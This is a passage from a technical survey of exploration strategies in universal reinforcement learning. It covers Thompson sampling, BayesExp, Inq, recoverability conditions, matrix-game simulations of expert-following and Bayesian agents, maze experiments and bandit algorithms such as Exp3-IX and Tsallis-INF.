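where w(ν) is its belief in environment ν. An experiment that decides between two equally likely environments has a gain of ln 2, or 0.69. An action whose outcome both environments predict equally has a gain of 0. At each decision, BayesExp calculates the highest gain that any policy can be expected to achieve over the effective horizon. If this exceeds the current threshold, it follows that policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it acts like AIξ. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

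An agent with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. If it starts with 1,000 equally likely environments, its total expected information gain is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. It can therefore start at most 69 explorations with an expected gain above 0.1, on average over these environments. If each exploration lasts for an effective horizon of 459 steps, that is fewer than 32,000 steps in total. This limit depends on how much the agent has left to learn, whereas FoE's exploration rate depends only on the block number.

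BayesExp tries to learn everything about its environment, including things that couldn't increase its reward. It is weakly optimal only if its effective horizon grows more slowly than t, since otherwise its explorations could take up a constant share of all steps.

### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, removed the distinction between exploring and exploiting. Their agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again. William Thompson proposed the method for bandit problems in 1933.

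In the example with the familiar action and a 1% chance of something better, this agent draws the second environment once in 100 draws on average and then tries the unfamiliar action. At 459 steps per draw, this takes about 46,000 steps, while AIξ would never try the unfamiliar action. The agent commits to each draw because some plans pay off only if completed. If it drew a new environment at every step and each draw had a 1% chance of favouring the right plan, the probability of following that plan for ten consecutive steps would be only $10^{-20}$.

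Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimum goes to zero in every environment of a countable class. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. It allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the probability of making one at step t goes to zero.

To see why it works, let μ be the true environment and ρ the one the agent has drawn. Every environment that keeps some of the agent's belief has a lasting chance of being drawn, so its best policy remains part of what the agent might do. With enough experience, the agent's remaining environments must nearly agree about the results of these policies. If $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ are the best policies for the two environments, then

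$$V^{\pi_\mu}_\mu\;\approx\;V^{\pi_\mu}_\rho\;\le\;V^{\pi_\rho}_\rho\;\approx\;V^{\pi_\rho}_\mu.$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_\rho$ is the best policy in ρ. The policy the agent follows is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment. The agent doesn't have to identify that environment, and it may never learn about things that no plausible best policy would encounter.

Commitment keeps Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal. In an example by Leike and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, but in infinitely many alternative environments, taking another action twice in a row after some step k gives a better reward. Each test can rule out only the environments whose k has already passed, so the agent has to keep testing. After the first of the two moves, switching back to the safe action would be better by (γ − γ²)/2, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99, but the agent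 is committed to the second move. This happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step would solve the problem, under strong assumptions about discounting.

Thompson sampling can also explore far too much. Leike and colleagues consider n + 1 slot machines. The first always pays 1 − ε. One of the others, each equally likely to be the one, always pays 1, and the rest pay 0. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and loses εn over n steps. Thompson sampling never draws an environment in which the first machine is best, so it tries n/2 machines on average before it finds the one that pays 1. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1 and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

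If the prior is sound, AIξ is right not to explore, since no other policy has a higher expected reward under that prior. Thompson sampling protects better against a prior that is far off, such as one that gives the true environment very little weight. But a bad prior can still affect it. If the class contains the Bayesian mixture itself, the prior can give the mixture a weight close to 1, and Thompson sampling then behaves like AIXI most of the time. It would still become optimal in the long run, but that might take a very long time.

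### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, the first agent to achieve strong asymptotic optimality in all computable stochastic environments. For every length m, Inq computes an expedition, which is the m-step plan from which it expects to learn the most. It also tracks expeditions that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago and could now continue.

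At each step, Inq takes the next action of a particular m-step expedition with probability

$$\min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\cdot\text{expected information gain}\Bigr\},$$

where η is a constant. If it picks none of the expeditions, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term limits the probability to 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for each two-step expedition and 1/36 for each three-step expedition. For each length m, there are up to m expeditions to start or continue, so their limits add up to 1/(m(m + 1)), and the total over all lengths is 1.

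Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. It chooses each step separately, so these random choices alone complete a three-step expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient. But if an agent committed to long expeditions, its value would plunge repeatedly, as happens with Thompson sampling on a small scale in the example with the safe action.

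The proof relies on Inq having only a finite amount to learn, which Cohen and colleagues ensure by making the prior weights fall slightly faster with program length than AIXI's do. The probability of exploring then goes to zero. Since that probability depends on the expected information gain, Inq must eventually expect to learn almost nothing from even the most informative expedition. It can therefore predict the results of every plan up to any fixed length, and its Bayes-optimal actions become optimal in the true environment.

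This argument works only if Inq's horizon stays bounded, as it does with geometric discounting. If the horizon kept growing, it could outgrow Inq's knowledge. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

Cohen and colleagues also tested approximate versions of the agents in small mazes with a single reward dispenser, averaging over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. They think Thompson sampling did worse because the agents could plan only six steps ahead. When the Thompson sampling agent drew an environment with a dispenser further away than that, it could not plan a path to any reward and moved at random, while the other two agents still had a reason to visit new cells.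 Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues had explicitly left that question open.

### When exploration does not cost too much

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it can still do from its current situation. To bound policy regret, Leike and colleagues need an assumption about the environment, which they call recoverability. An environment μ with best policy $\pi_\mu$ is recoverable if

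$$\sup_{\pi}\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\mu}_\mu\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]\Bigr|\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The first term is the best value available at step t to an agent that has acted optimally from the start. The second is the best value available to an agent that has followed some other policy π until then. Even after the worst possible start, switching to the best policy must recover almost all the value if t is large. Heaven-hell does not meet this condition, because the difference after a curse stays at 1.

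In a recoverable environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps t, if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon also grows more slowly than t. Thompson sampling is such an agent, so the result applies to it, though the theorem gives no rate.

Recoverability depends on the discount function as well as the environment. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that has just defected needs one round to restore cooperation, and it loses 3 points out of a maximum of 4 in that round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next round always has 1% of the remaining discount weight, so the loss of value stays at 0.0075 and tit-for-tat isn't recoverable under geometric discounting. If the discount weight at step t is $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the effective horizon grows as √t. The loss is then about 0.004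 at step 10,000 and 0.0004 at step one million, and it tends to zero, so tit-for-tat is recoverable.

The two kinds of guarantee are hard to combine. Inq's strong optimality requires a bounded horizon, but with a bounded horizon, an environment counts as recoverable only if mistakes become ever easier to recover from.

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter instead consider average rewards without discounting and limit how long recovery may take. Roughly, an environment is value-stable if, after any k steps, some policy can return to the optimal level of reward with high probability while losing a total amount of reward that grows more slowly than k. For instance, recovery may take 100 steps after 10,000 steps of mistakes and 1,000 steps after a million.

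A self-optimising policy can be constructed for any countable class of such environments. It alternates between exploiting the environment that currently fits best and testing others, in phases that grow longer over time. Slow recovery doesn't prevent learning, because the phases can become longer than the recovery time. Hutter's 2002 theorem also requires that such a policy exist, so AIξ should reach the optimal average in these classes without added exploration.

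Value-stability allows longer recovery times than Poland and Hutter's result for FoE, which requires a good strategy to recover within a fixed number of steps. FoE's blocks grow on a schedule fixed in advance, so a recovery time of √k would outgrow them under the published schedules. The version of hell with an exit is not value-stable, because getting out after k steps takes another k steps of praying.

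## Simulations of expert-following and Bayesian agents

The theorems about FoE and AIξ describe the agents' long-run behavior but not their first few thousand steps. In their paper on repeated matrix games, Poland and Hutter let both agents play five two-player games, against simple opponents and against each other. AIξ often learned within 100 rounds, while FoE needed thousands. However, AIξ gave up too early on opponents that reward patience, which FoE did not do.

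### The agents and their settings

In each round of a matrix game, both players choose one of two actions at the same time, and each then sees the other's choice. All rewards lie between 0 and 4. In three of the games, the two actions amount to defecting and cooperating. The table shows the agent's reward per round:

| Game | Both defect | Only the agent defects | Only the agent cooperates | Both cooperate |
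|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

FoE's experts were the 16 lookup tables whose moves depend only on the previous round, each with equal weight and a random first move. Poland and Hutter mostly used the faster variant, which learns from every block, and let block length grow as $t^{0.24}$. At this rate, a run of 20,000 rounds has about 3,760 blocks, and the last is seven rounds long. About 640 of the blocks are exploratory, which gives each expert about 40 tests. With the published rate of $t^{1/8}$, blocks would have grown to only three rounds.

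AIξ modeled its opponent as a two-state Markov player, whose move probabilities depend only on the two moves of the previous round. Those moves can combine in four ways, so the model has four unknown probabilities, and AIξ started by treating all their values as equally likely. If the opponent cooperated in c of the n rounds that followed a certain combination, AIξ's estimated probability of cooperation in the next such round is (c + 1)/(n + 2). After three cooperative replies out of three, the estimate is 4/5.

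To choose a move, AIξ considered every possible sequence of outcomes over the next eight rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are $4^8$ = 65,536 sequences. For the following move it looked seven rounds ahead, then six, and so on down to two, before starting again at eight. Poland and Hutter also tested an agent that always looks eight rounds ahead. It did worse because it could begin a plan and drop it one round later, when its horizon had moved.

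AIξ also started without information about the rewards. It averaged over a set of possible losses, to which Poland and Hutter added one that never occurs, a loss of −16, equivalent to a huge gain. If the six candidates (0 to 4 and −16) have equal weight, an untested outcome has an expected loss of −1, lower than any real loss. This favored exploration even if AIξ's first losses were low. The incentive disappears once AIξ has observed all four outcomes of a round, so it can't help AIξ discover how an opponent responds to longer sequences of moves.

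Runs lasted 20,000 rounds if FoE took part and usually 100 if it didn't. If any player made random choices, Poland and Hutter repeated the run ten times and usually reported the average.

### Prisoner's dilemma

Against an opponent that moves at random, AIξ soon defected in every round, which is optimal because its moves don't affect such an opponent. It soon cooperated with tit-for-tat and with "two tit for tat", which cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row. After a few exploratory moves it made almost no further mistakes, so the share of wrong moves fell as 1/t.

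AIξ did not learn to cooperate with "three tit for tat". Looking eight rounds ahead would have been enough for an agent that knew this opponent. Compared with mutual defection, it would lose 3 points on three unanswered cooperative moves and then gain 10 from five rounds of mutual cooperation. But AIξ's models contain only a randomised imitation of this opponent, which answers each cooperative move with a fixed probability. This probability should be 1/2 for two tit for tat and 1/3 for three, for an average wait of two or three rounds. Poland and Hutter give about 0.57 for three tit for tat, which must be a mistake, since a more demanding opponent can't be quicker to answer. Each unanswered attempt also lowers AIξ's estimate of the probability, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4.

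Poland and Hutter trace the failure to the size of the planning tree. AIξ assigns the branch where cooperation is finally rewarded a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of moves needed to reach it. The subtree below that branch would have to be exponentially large to contain enough predicted reward to compensate. Each additional round of planning multiplies the number of possible courses by four, so a deeper search soon becomes infeasible.

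FoE learned to cooperate with three tit for tat and with even more demanding versions. It doesn't need a model of the opponent, because one of its 16 experts always cooperates and regularly gets control. From about round 2,800, blocks last at least five rounds, long enough for this expert to earn more than the defecting one. Blocks would not have reached that length during the run under the published schedule, so FoE's success probably depended on the faster schedule used here.

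The agents did badly against each other. Two copies of AIξ always made the same move, because both saw the same history from the same position, so neither found out how the other would react to a different move. When Poland and Hutter gave the second copy a different search depth, the two did not learn to cooperate at all. Two FoE agents usually ended up defecting, as did FoE and AIξ when they played each other. FoE plays almost at random at first, and against a random opponent defecting earns 2.5 per round, while cooperating earns 1.5.

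### Stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, and a hunter who doesn't trust the other can chase rabbits instead. Mutual cooperation is best for both, but AIξ reached it less often than in the prisoner's dilemma and failed to reach it against two tit for tat. With a search depth of nine, it succeeded against two tit for tat but still failed against three tit for tat. The variant with a constant depth failed against two tit for tat even at a depth of nine.

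Poland and Hutter explain that defecting earns a fairly high payoff in this game, so AIξ has little reason to explore. The payoffs support this explanation, since mutual cooperation earns 2 points more than mutual defection in both games, but an unanswered cooperative move loses 2 points in the stag hunt and only 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

FoE learned to cooperate with both opponents. Poland and Hutter also used this game to compare FoE's two variants. The original learns only from exploratory blocks, while the faster one uses every observation. The original needed 100,000 rounds to reach the average performance that the faster one reached in 20,000, and its variance was twice as high.

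FoE and AIξ learned to cooperate with each other in almost half of the runs, as did two FoE agents. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p per round and defecting earns 2 + p. Cooperation is therefore the better choice even within a single round once p exceeds 2/3, so a lucky start can be enough to establish it. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p makes cooperation better within a round. The published curves for these pairings average only the lucky runs, so they don't show how the agents perform across all runs.

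### Chicken

In Poland and Hutter's version of this game, two coauthors each try to leave the work to the other. If they take turns, each earns 2.5 per round, compared with 2 if both always cooperate. Either player does best by always defecting while the other cooperates, which makes that player the "dominant defector".

Both agents adapted to an opponent that alternates between its two actions. They differed against a stubborn opponent, which cooperates only after the agent has defected three times in a row. An agent that holds out loses 3 points over those three rounds and regains them in the first round in which the opponent yields. AIξ still gave in and cooperated, although it learned to dominate an opponent that yields after two defections. FoE kept defecting until the stubborn opponent yielded. Poland and Hutter report in their main paper on FoE, which uses slightly different payoffs,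 that it learned to dominate any opponent that yields after a fixed number of defections, even a high number.

When the two agents met, AIξ usually won. Against FoE's nearly random opening play, defecting earns AIξ an average of 2 per round and cooperating earns 1.5, so AIξ soon defects in every round. FoE can then earn 1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, and it learns to cooperate. In a minority of runs, FoE happened to defect so often that AIξ cooperated instead, which is the better reply to an opponent that defects more than two-thirds of the time. Two AIξ agents had the same symmetry problem as before, but when one searched nine rounds ahead instead of eight, it became the dominant defector.

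These results led Poland and Hutter to call it "questionable" whether a universally optimal balance between exploration and exploitation exists. AIξ profits from learning fast when it plays FoE, but loses to the stubborn opponent because it explores too little. A few runs of one game are weak evidence for such a general doubt, but a simple argument also supports it. Suppose one opponent yields after three defections and another never yields. They behave identically until the agent has defected three times. Continuing to defect is right against the first but loses a point per round against the second. However many times an agent is willing to defect, some possible opponent would have yielded after one more defection. The best balance therefore depends on how common each kind of opponent is.

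### Battle of the sexes and matching pennies

In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Each earns 4 for meeting at their own favourite place, 2 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. Poland and Hutter report results similar to those for chicken. FoE and AIξ both adapted to an alternating partner. Against a partner that gives in only after the agent has insisted three times, FoE got its way but AIξ gave in. When the two agents played each other, AIξ always dominated. Unlike in chicken, two AIξ agents learned to take turns, which earns each an average of 3 per round.

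In matching pennies, both players show a coin. One earns 4 if the coins match, the other earns 4 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. Only choosing at random guarantees a player an average of 2 per round. The expert-following agent and AIξ both learned to exploit an opponent that alternates between heads and tails. When they played each other, AIξ made a small early gain, but neither had an advantage in the long run. When two identical AIξ agents played each other, they always made the same choice, so the one rewarded for matching won every round.

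### Small classes and hand-set parameters

Poland and Hutter restricted both agents to the previous round to keep the computation feasible. It is doubtful that either agent's results show how a universal agent would learn, though Poland and Hutter expected them to be a good indication. If FoE had used all programs as experts with the published entering times, no expert with a weight of 1/2 or less would have become active within 20,000 rounds. If AIξ had used all programs as models, they would have included a fairly short program that matched three tit for tat exactly, so AIξ might have been more patient with that opponent. Part of the contrast between the agents may therefore come from AIξ having to play opponents that its models couldn't describe.

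The outcomes also depend on the search depth, the loss of −16 and the growth of the blocks, all of which Poland and Hutter set by hand. A single extra round of lookahead reversed one of the stag hunt results. Ten runs per pairing are too few to estimate how often two learners end up cooperating.

### Bayesian agents in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared AIξ with several of its variants, but not with FoE. The standard test is a 10 × 10 maze with one reward dispenser. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stands still, and it sees only which of the neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The dispenser looks like an empty tile and gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent is on it.

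The agents planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures per move and a discount factor of 0.99. In the simpler version, they knew the maze's layout and had to find the dispenser, which they considered equally likely to be on any free tile. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. According to John Aslanides's accompanying thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), runs usually lasted 200 steps and always used the same maze.

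Thompson sampling, which has the stronger guarantee, earned clearly less reward than AIξ. None of its 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. One reason is that the agent picks a tile from its beliefs, walks there and waits until it is time to pick again. Four steps without a reward rule out a tile with more than 99% confidence, so any further waiting is wasted. The other reason is the short planning horizon, which Cohen and colleagues later blamed for similar results in their mazes. A longer horizon would help with distant tiles but also lengthen the waiting.

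Thompson sampling needs less computation than AIξ because it plans with one possible maze at a time, while AIξ plans with all of them. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a ten-step horizon and 100 milliseconds per move, the gap between them narrowed. AIξ's advantage in the standard test therefore came partly from using more computation.

Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp but report no result for it. They did test an agent that always follows BayesExp's exploration policy, which maximises expected information gain. According to *AIXIjs*, this agent visited an average of 77% of the reachable tiles when it knew the layout and 99% when it had to learn the layout too. With a known layout, the agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser, so it then moves at random.

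AIξ also explored more when it had to learn the layout, but the two publications differ on whether this helped. According to the paper, AIξ performed significantly better, while the thesis reports considerably lower rewards because AIξ sometimes left the dispenser to look for others. The thesis also tests a version of the dogmatic prior. AIξ started in a corner, almost certain that the neighbouring tiles were traps, and stayed there for the whole run even though the maze had no traps.

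The thesis leaves one result unexplained. Two agents that seek improbable observations and ignore reward earned more than AIξ. Once they had found the dispenser, they stayed there because it was the only unpredictable thing in the maze. Aslanides had expected that no Bayesian agent with the same models and prior would earn more than AIξ, and more than tripling the number of simulated futures for AIξ didn't change the result. He considered a bug possible but unlikely.

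The fixed maze may partly explain this. AIξ maximises expected reward over all the dispenser positions it considers possible, so an agent that searches in a different order can do better when the dispenser is always in the same place. Similarly, when the dispenser gave a reward at every step, an agent that acts on the first hypothesis in its list until an observation contradicts it clearly outperformed AIξ, because its list began with tiles near the start. With the random dispenser, the same agent never left the starting tile. If the dispenser is on that tile, ten steps there without a reward have a probability of about one in a million, but they don't strictly contradict the hypothesis.

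The thesis also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without modelling the environment. The Q-learning agent took a random action in 5% of steps and rarely found the dispenser. Its average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) nevertheless prove a strong guarantee for AIQI, an agent that explores in the same way. AIQI learns to predict the discounted reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but the probability that it picks one at random instead never falls. For any margin ε, suitable settings bring AIQI's value to within ε of the optimum in the long run, if its class of predictors includes the true distribution of its own future rewards. Kim and Lee also ran experiments with a computable approximation.

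The guarantee sets no time limit. Like other agents that explore by single random actions, AIQI can take an extremely long time to find a reward that requires a particular sequence of moves.

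## What the exploration costs and how much of it can be avoided

In January 2005, Poland and Hutter called FoE's exploration rate "quite high" and suspected that less "cautious" master algorithms would do better on many practical problems. By July, they were calling FoE "too defensive" and thought its behaviour acceptable only if the class contains only good experts. Both papers present this as a judgement and do not calculate how much exploration would have been enough.

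### The price of a fixed schedule

FoE still explores in 10% of blocks around block 10,000 and in 1% around block 100 million. With two equally weighted experts, it picks the worse one in half of the blocks where it explores.

Far fewer trials are enough if the losses are random and independent, with a fixed average for each expert. The survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi covers this case, in which the necessary number of trials grows only with the logarithm of time. Suppose each loss is either 0 or 1, and that the worse expert loses with probability p and the better one with probability q. An algorithm that does well on all problems of this kind must, in the long run, try the worse expert about

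$$\frac{\ln T}{p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}$$

times in T blocks, and some algorithms need no more than that. The table compares this number with FoE's exploratory trials of the worse expert:

| Blocks | FoE | Enough for losses of 0.8 and 0.2 | Enough for losses of 0.5 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 667 | 11 | 451 |
| 100 million | 667,000 | 22 | 902 |

FoE's schedule runs a reasonable number of tests early on if the experts are hard to tell apart. Later it runs too many, because the number of tests keeps growing as $T^{3/4}$ even when it is clear which expert is best.

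The resulting regret depends on how bad the worse expert is. With average losses of 0.8 and 0.2, the unnecessary tests add about 400 to FoE's total loss in the first 10,000 blocks, or 0.04 per block. Over 100 million blocks, they add 0.004 per block. With losses of 0.21 and 0.20, they add only 7 in the first 10,000 blocks. Exploration is therefore tolerable in a class of good experts. It is also tolerable in the long run if the worst an expert can do is lose 1 per step, but not if an expert can do permanent damage.

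Small prior weights are a separate and much larger problem. For the 500-bit strategy in Poland and Hutter's example, the constant in FoE's regret bound is $2^{11000}$. Some of this comes from the late entering times, but removing them would not make the strategy practical to find. FoE draws experts from the prior when it explores, so the expected number of tests of this strategy stays below one until about block $2^{666}$. More exploration would bring the first test forward, but even a master that explored in every block would need about $2^{500}$ blocks to reach it.

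Better exploration therefore can't solve the problem for the class of all programs. The rest of this section is mostly about small classes, where the exploration rate determines how fast the master learns.

### Learning from every block

FoE learns only from its exploratory blocks. Poland showed in 2005 that forced exploration is unnecessary if the master learns from every block. His variant always follows the perturbed leader and divides the chosen expert's observed loss by the probability of choosing that expert.

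Such a master returns to an expert it has neglected because only the expert in control can add to its estimated total loss. Suppose expert A has an estimated total loss of 100 and expert B has 130. As long as the master follows A, A's total grows and B's stays at 130. If A loses 0.2 per block, the two are level after about 150 blocks, and the random bonuses will usually lead the master to try B before that. Poland calls this self-stabilisation.

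With rewards instead of losses, the effect reverses. Only the expert in control can then improve its record, so a master could stay with a mediocre expert merely because it chose that expert first. Poland therefore brings back forced exploration for rewards, at a rate of $\sqrt{n\ln n/t}$ for n experts. For two experts, the rate is 1.2% at block 10,000, compared with FoE's 10%.

The proof also shows why the variant learns faster. Suppose an expert leads with probability p and loses 1 in a one-step block. Its record grows by 1/p, and its score worsens by η/p, where η is the learning rate. Exponential bonuses keep the leader stable, so the expert's probability of leading falls by at most a fraction η/p of its value. The absolute drop is therefore at most p · η/p = η, however rarely the expert leads. Over all n experts, the extra loss from not seeing one step ahead is at most nη per block. The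 corresponding bound for FoE is $\eta n^2/\gamma$, with γ the exploration rate, because the master divides by the small probability of exploring an expert even if that expert is nearly always the leader.

Only two costs remain in expected regret, one from the bonuses and one from the missing look ahead:

$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta_T}+n\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\;\le\;2\sqrt{2nT\ln n}\qquad\text{for}\quad \eta_t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2nt}}.$$

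For two experts, this is 333 after 10,000 blocks and about 33,000 after 100 million. Poland's best bound for learning only from exploratory blocks is about 2,600 and 1.2 million after the same numbers of blocks.

The master can also use a higher learning rate, which matters most when the experts perform almost equally well. At block 10,000 its rate is 0.0042, four times FoE's. If one of two experts is worse by 0.1 per block, then, ignoring estimation errors, the master follows the worse expert in about 0.8% of blocks at this point, compared with 18% of non-exploratory blocks for FoE. In such cases, FoE loses more from its low learning rate than from its exploration.

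All this assumes that the master knows the probability with which each expert leads. Poland's computable version estimates it from repeated draws of the bonuses, as the faster variant of FoE did in the game experiments. His proof requires $2t^2\ln(2\sqrt t)$ repetitions at step t, which is about 60,000 at step 100 and a billion at step 10,000. The first 10,000 steps would take 3.4 trillion repetitions. The estimates add at most $7\sqrt T$ to the regret bound, so the variant still saves experience, but it requires more computation.

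### Geometric resampling

Ten years later, *Importance Weighting Without Importance Weights* (Neu and Bartók, 2015) removed nearly all of this computation. The master draws new bonuses until the same expert leads again and counts the draws, K. On average K equals 1/p, so the master can use K without computing the probability p. If the expert leads with probability 1/4, for example, this takes four draws on average. The master multiplies the observed loss by K and adds the result to the expert's record. The repeated draws are used only to produce K and don't lead to any actions.

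The procedure is called geometric resampling, after the distribution of K. It needs few draws on average because the experts that require many draws rarely lead. An expert that leads with probability p requires 1/p draws on average when it leads, so it contributes one expected draw per block, and n experts contribute n. For two experts and 10,000 blocks, the total is about 20,000 draws instead of 3.4 trillion.

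A single K is a very noisy estimate of 1/p, but Neu and Bartók prove that the quantity through which the noise enters the regret bound at most doubles. Their expected regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{2nT(\ln n+1)},$$

or 781 for two experts and 10,000 blocks. Poland's bound for his computable version is about 1,030, so the cheaper method comes with a slightly better guarantee. It does need the number of blocks in advance to set the learning rate.

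With bad luck, the master could keep drawing for a very long time, so Neu and Bartók stop after M draws and use M as the multiplier. In the example, M is 29. The cap makes the loss estimates too low for rarely chosen experts. An expert that leads with probability 0.01 gets, on average, only a quarter of its true loss added to its record. This bias doesn't harm the guarantee and is even useful, because it makes these experts look better than they are, so the master chooses them again sooner.

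*Note on Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader in Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problems* (2025) describes a faster procedure for problems where the learner chooses several options at once and sees the loss of each. In the simpler case of a single choice and equal weights, the expert with the r-th lowest estimated loss can lead only if its bonus is the largest among the first r experts, which happens with probability 1/r. The procedure makes this condition hold in every draw by swapping the expert's bonus with the largest of these r bonuses, and it multiplies the final count by r to compensate. The average number of draws for n experts falls from n to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 3.4 instead of 16 for 16 experts.

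### High confidence without forced exploration

These improvements concern expected regret. A bound that holds with high probability, such as FoE's, must also cover unlucky runs in which a good expert's record becomes far too high. The usual protection was to force the learner to try every option about $\sqrt T$ times or more. Neu (2015) proved in *Explore no more* that this forced exploration is unnecessary, though many researchers had thought it indispensable.

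His algorithm, Exp3-IX, is a version of Exp3 that never explores on purpose. When it observes the loss ℓ of an option it chose with probability p, it records

$$\frac{\ell}{p+\gamma}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{\ell}{p}.$$

For two options and 10,000 steps, Neu's formula gives γ = 0.0042. When the algorithm picks an option with probability 0.5 and a loss of 0.5, it records a loss of 0.99 instead of 1, a negligible change. If the probability is 0.001, it records 97 instead of 500, and on average it records only a fifth of the option's true loss. It therefore underestimates the losses of options it rarely tries and is more likely to choose them again, an effect Neu calls implicit exploration. The cap in geometric resampling has a similar effect.

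The main step in the proof shows how well this works. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recorded total of every one of the K options exceeds its true total by at most

$$\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2\gamma}.$$

For two options, 10,000 steps and a failure probability of one in a hundred million, this is about 2,300. The corresponding term in FoE's bound is 10,278, which is most of the bound.

A version of Exp3-IX with falling rates works without advance knowledge of the game's length. Its bound also holds for every confidence level at once, so the failure probability can shrink as $1/T^2$, as in Poland and Hutter's proof of asymptotic optimality. For two options and 100 million steps, the regret is then at most 1.3 million, compared with 16.5 million for FoE. Tuning the algorithm to a known length and confidence level lowers the bound to 245,000, about half the figure for Exp3.P.

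Neu tested Exp3-IX on ten options over a million steps. Eight options had an average loss of 0.5, and the ninth had 0.4. The tenth started at 0.6 and dropped to 0.1 halfway through, changing from the worst option to the best. Over 50 runs at each of a wide range of settings, Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P and adapted to the change more reliably than plain Exp3. This is one artificial problem, but it includes the kind of reversal that is supposed to justify forced exploration.

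Neu also noticed that in several experiments his algorithms still tried every option roughly $\sqrt T$ times, or about 1,000 times in a million steps, though nothing forced them to. FoE would give each of ten experts about 4,200 exploratory blocks. His paper left open whether guarantees this strong require $\sqrt T$ trials.

### Keeping the worst-case bound and exploring little

Neither Poland's variant nor Exp3-IX comes with a proof that it explores only logarithmically often when the losses are random and independent. Algorithms with that property and a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt T$ are called "best of both worlds" algorithms. They require no advance information about the kind of environment.

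An adversary could wait until the master rarely tests a bad expert and then make that expert good. This doesn't cause regret immediately, because regret compares total losses and the expert's earlier losses still count. Suppose expert A has lost 2,000 and expert B 8,000 after 10,000 blocks. Even if A loses 1 in every later block and B loses nothing, B needs 6,000 blocks to catch up. Until then, a master that has followed A throughout has no regret with respect to B. It can also detect the danger without testing B, because it observes A's rising losses.

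A master that had to react sooner would need to meet a stricter standard, such as the loss of the best sequence of experts with a limited number of changes. Neu also gives an algorithm for this standard, which shifts a small part of every option's weight to the others after each step so that no option's weight becomes negligible. For two options, a million steps and one change, its regret is at most 0.029 per step with 95% probability, compared with 0.012 for Exp3-IX against the best fixed option. FoE's guarantee concerns only fixed experts, so the need to notice changes can't justify its exploration rate.

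The best-known algorithm of this type is Tsallis-INF, by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin (2021). It replaces exponential weights with probabilities that fall as the square of an option's estimated deficit. If one of two options is worse by Δ per step and the estimates are accurate, the algorithm chooses it at step t with a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{(1+\Delta\sqrt t)^2}.$$

For Δ = 0.6, this probability is 1 in 3,700 at step 10,000 and 1 in 36 million at step 100 million. The worse option gets about 17 trials in the first 10,000 steps and 43 in the first 100 million, compared with 667 and 667,000 under FoE's schedule. Estimation errors raise these numbers, but Zimmert and Seldin prove that the expected regret stays within a constant factor of ln T/Δ for two options. In the worst case, the expected regret is of order $\sqrt{nT}$, which matches the lower bound for bandit feedback. These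 bounds don't settle Neu's question, because expected regret can be low even if a few runs have very high regret.

The perturbed leader can do the same with different bonuses. In *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader Achieves Best-of-Both-Worlds for Bandit Problems* (2023), Junya Honda, Shinji Ito and Taira Tsuchiya draw them from a Fréchet distribution. Such a bonus exceeds a large number x with probability about $1/x^2$, compared with $e^{-x}$ for an exponential bonus. An expert 60 points behind therefore still leads about once in 3,600 blocks with Fréchet bonuses, but practically never with exponential ones. Very rare tests would be a problem because dividing a single loss by a tiny probability can badly distort the record. The heavier tail keeps the tests frequent enough for usable estimates and rare enough to add little loss. Geometric resampling supplies the multipliers.

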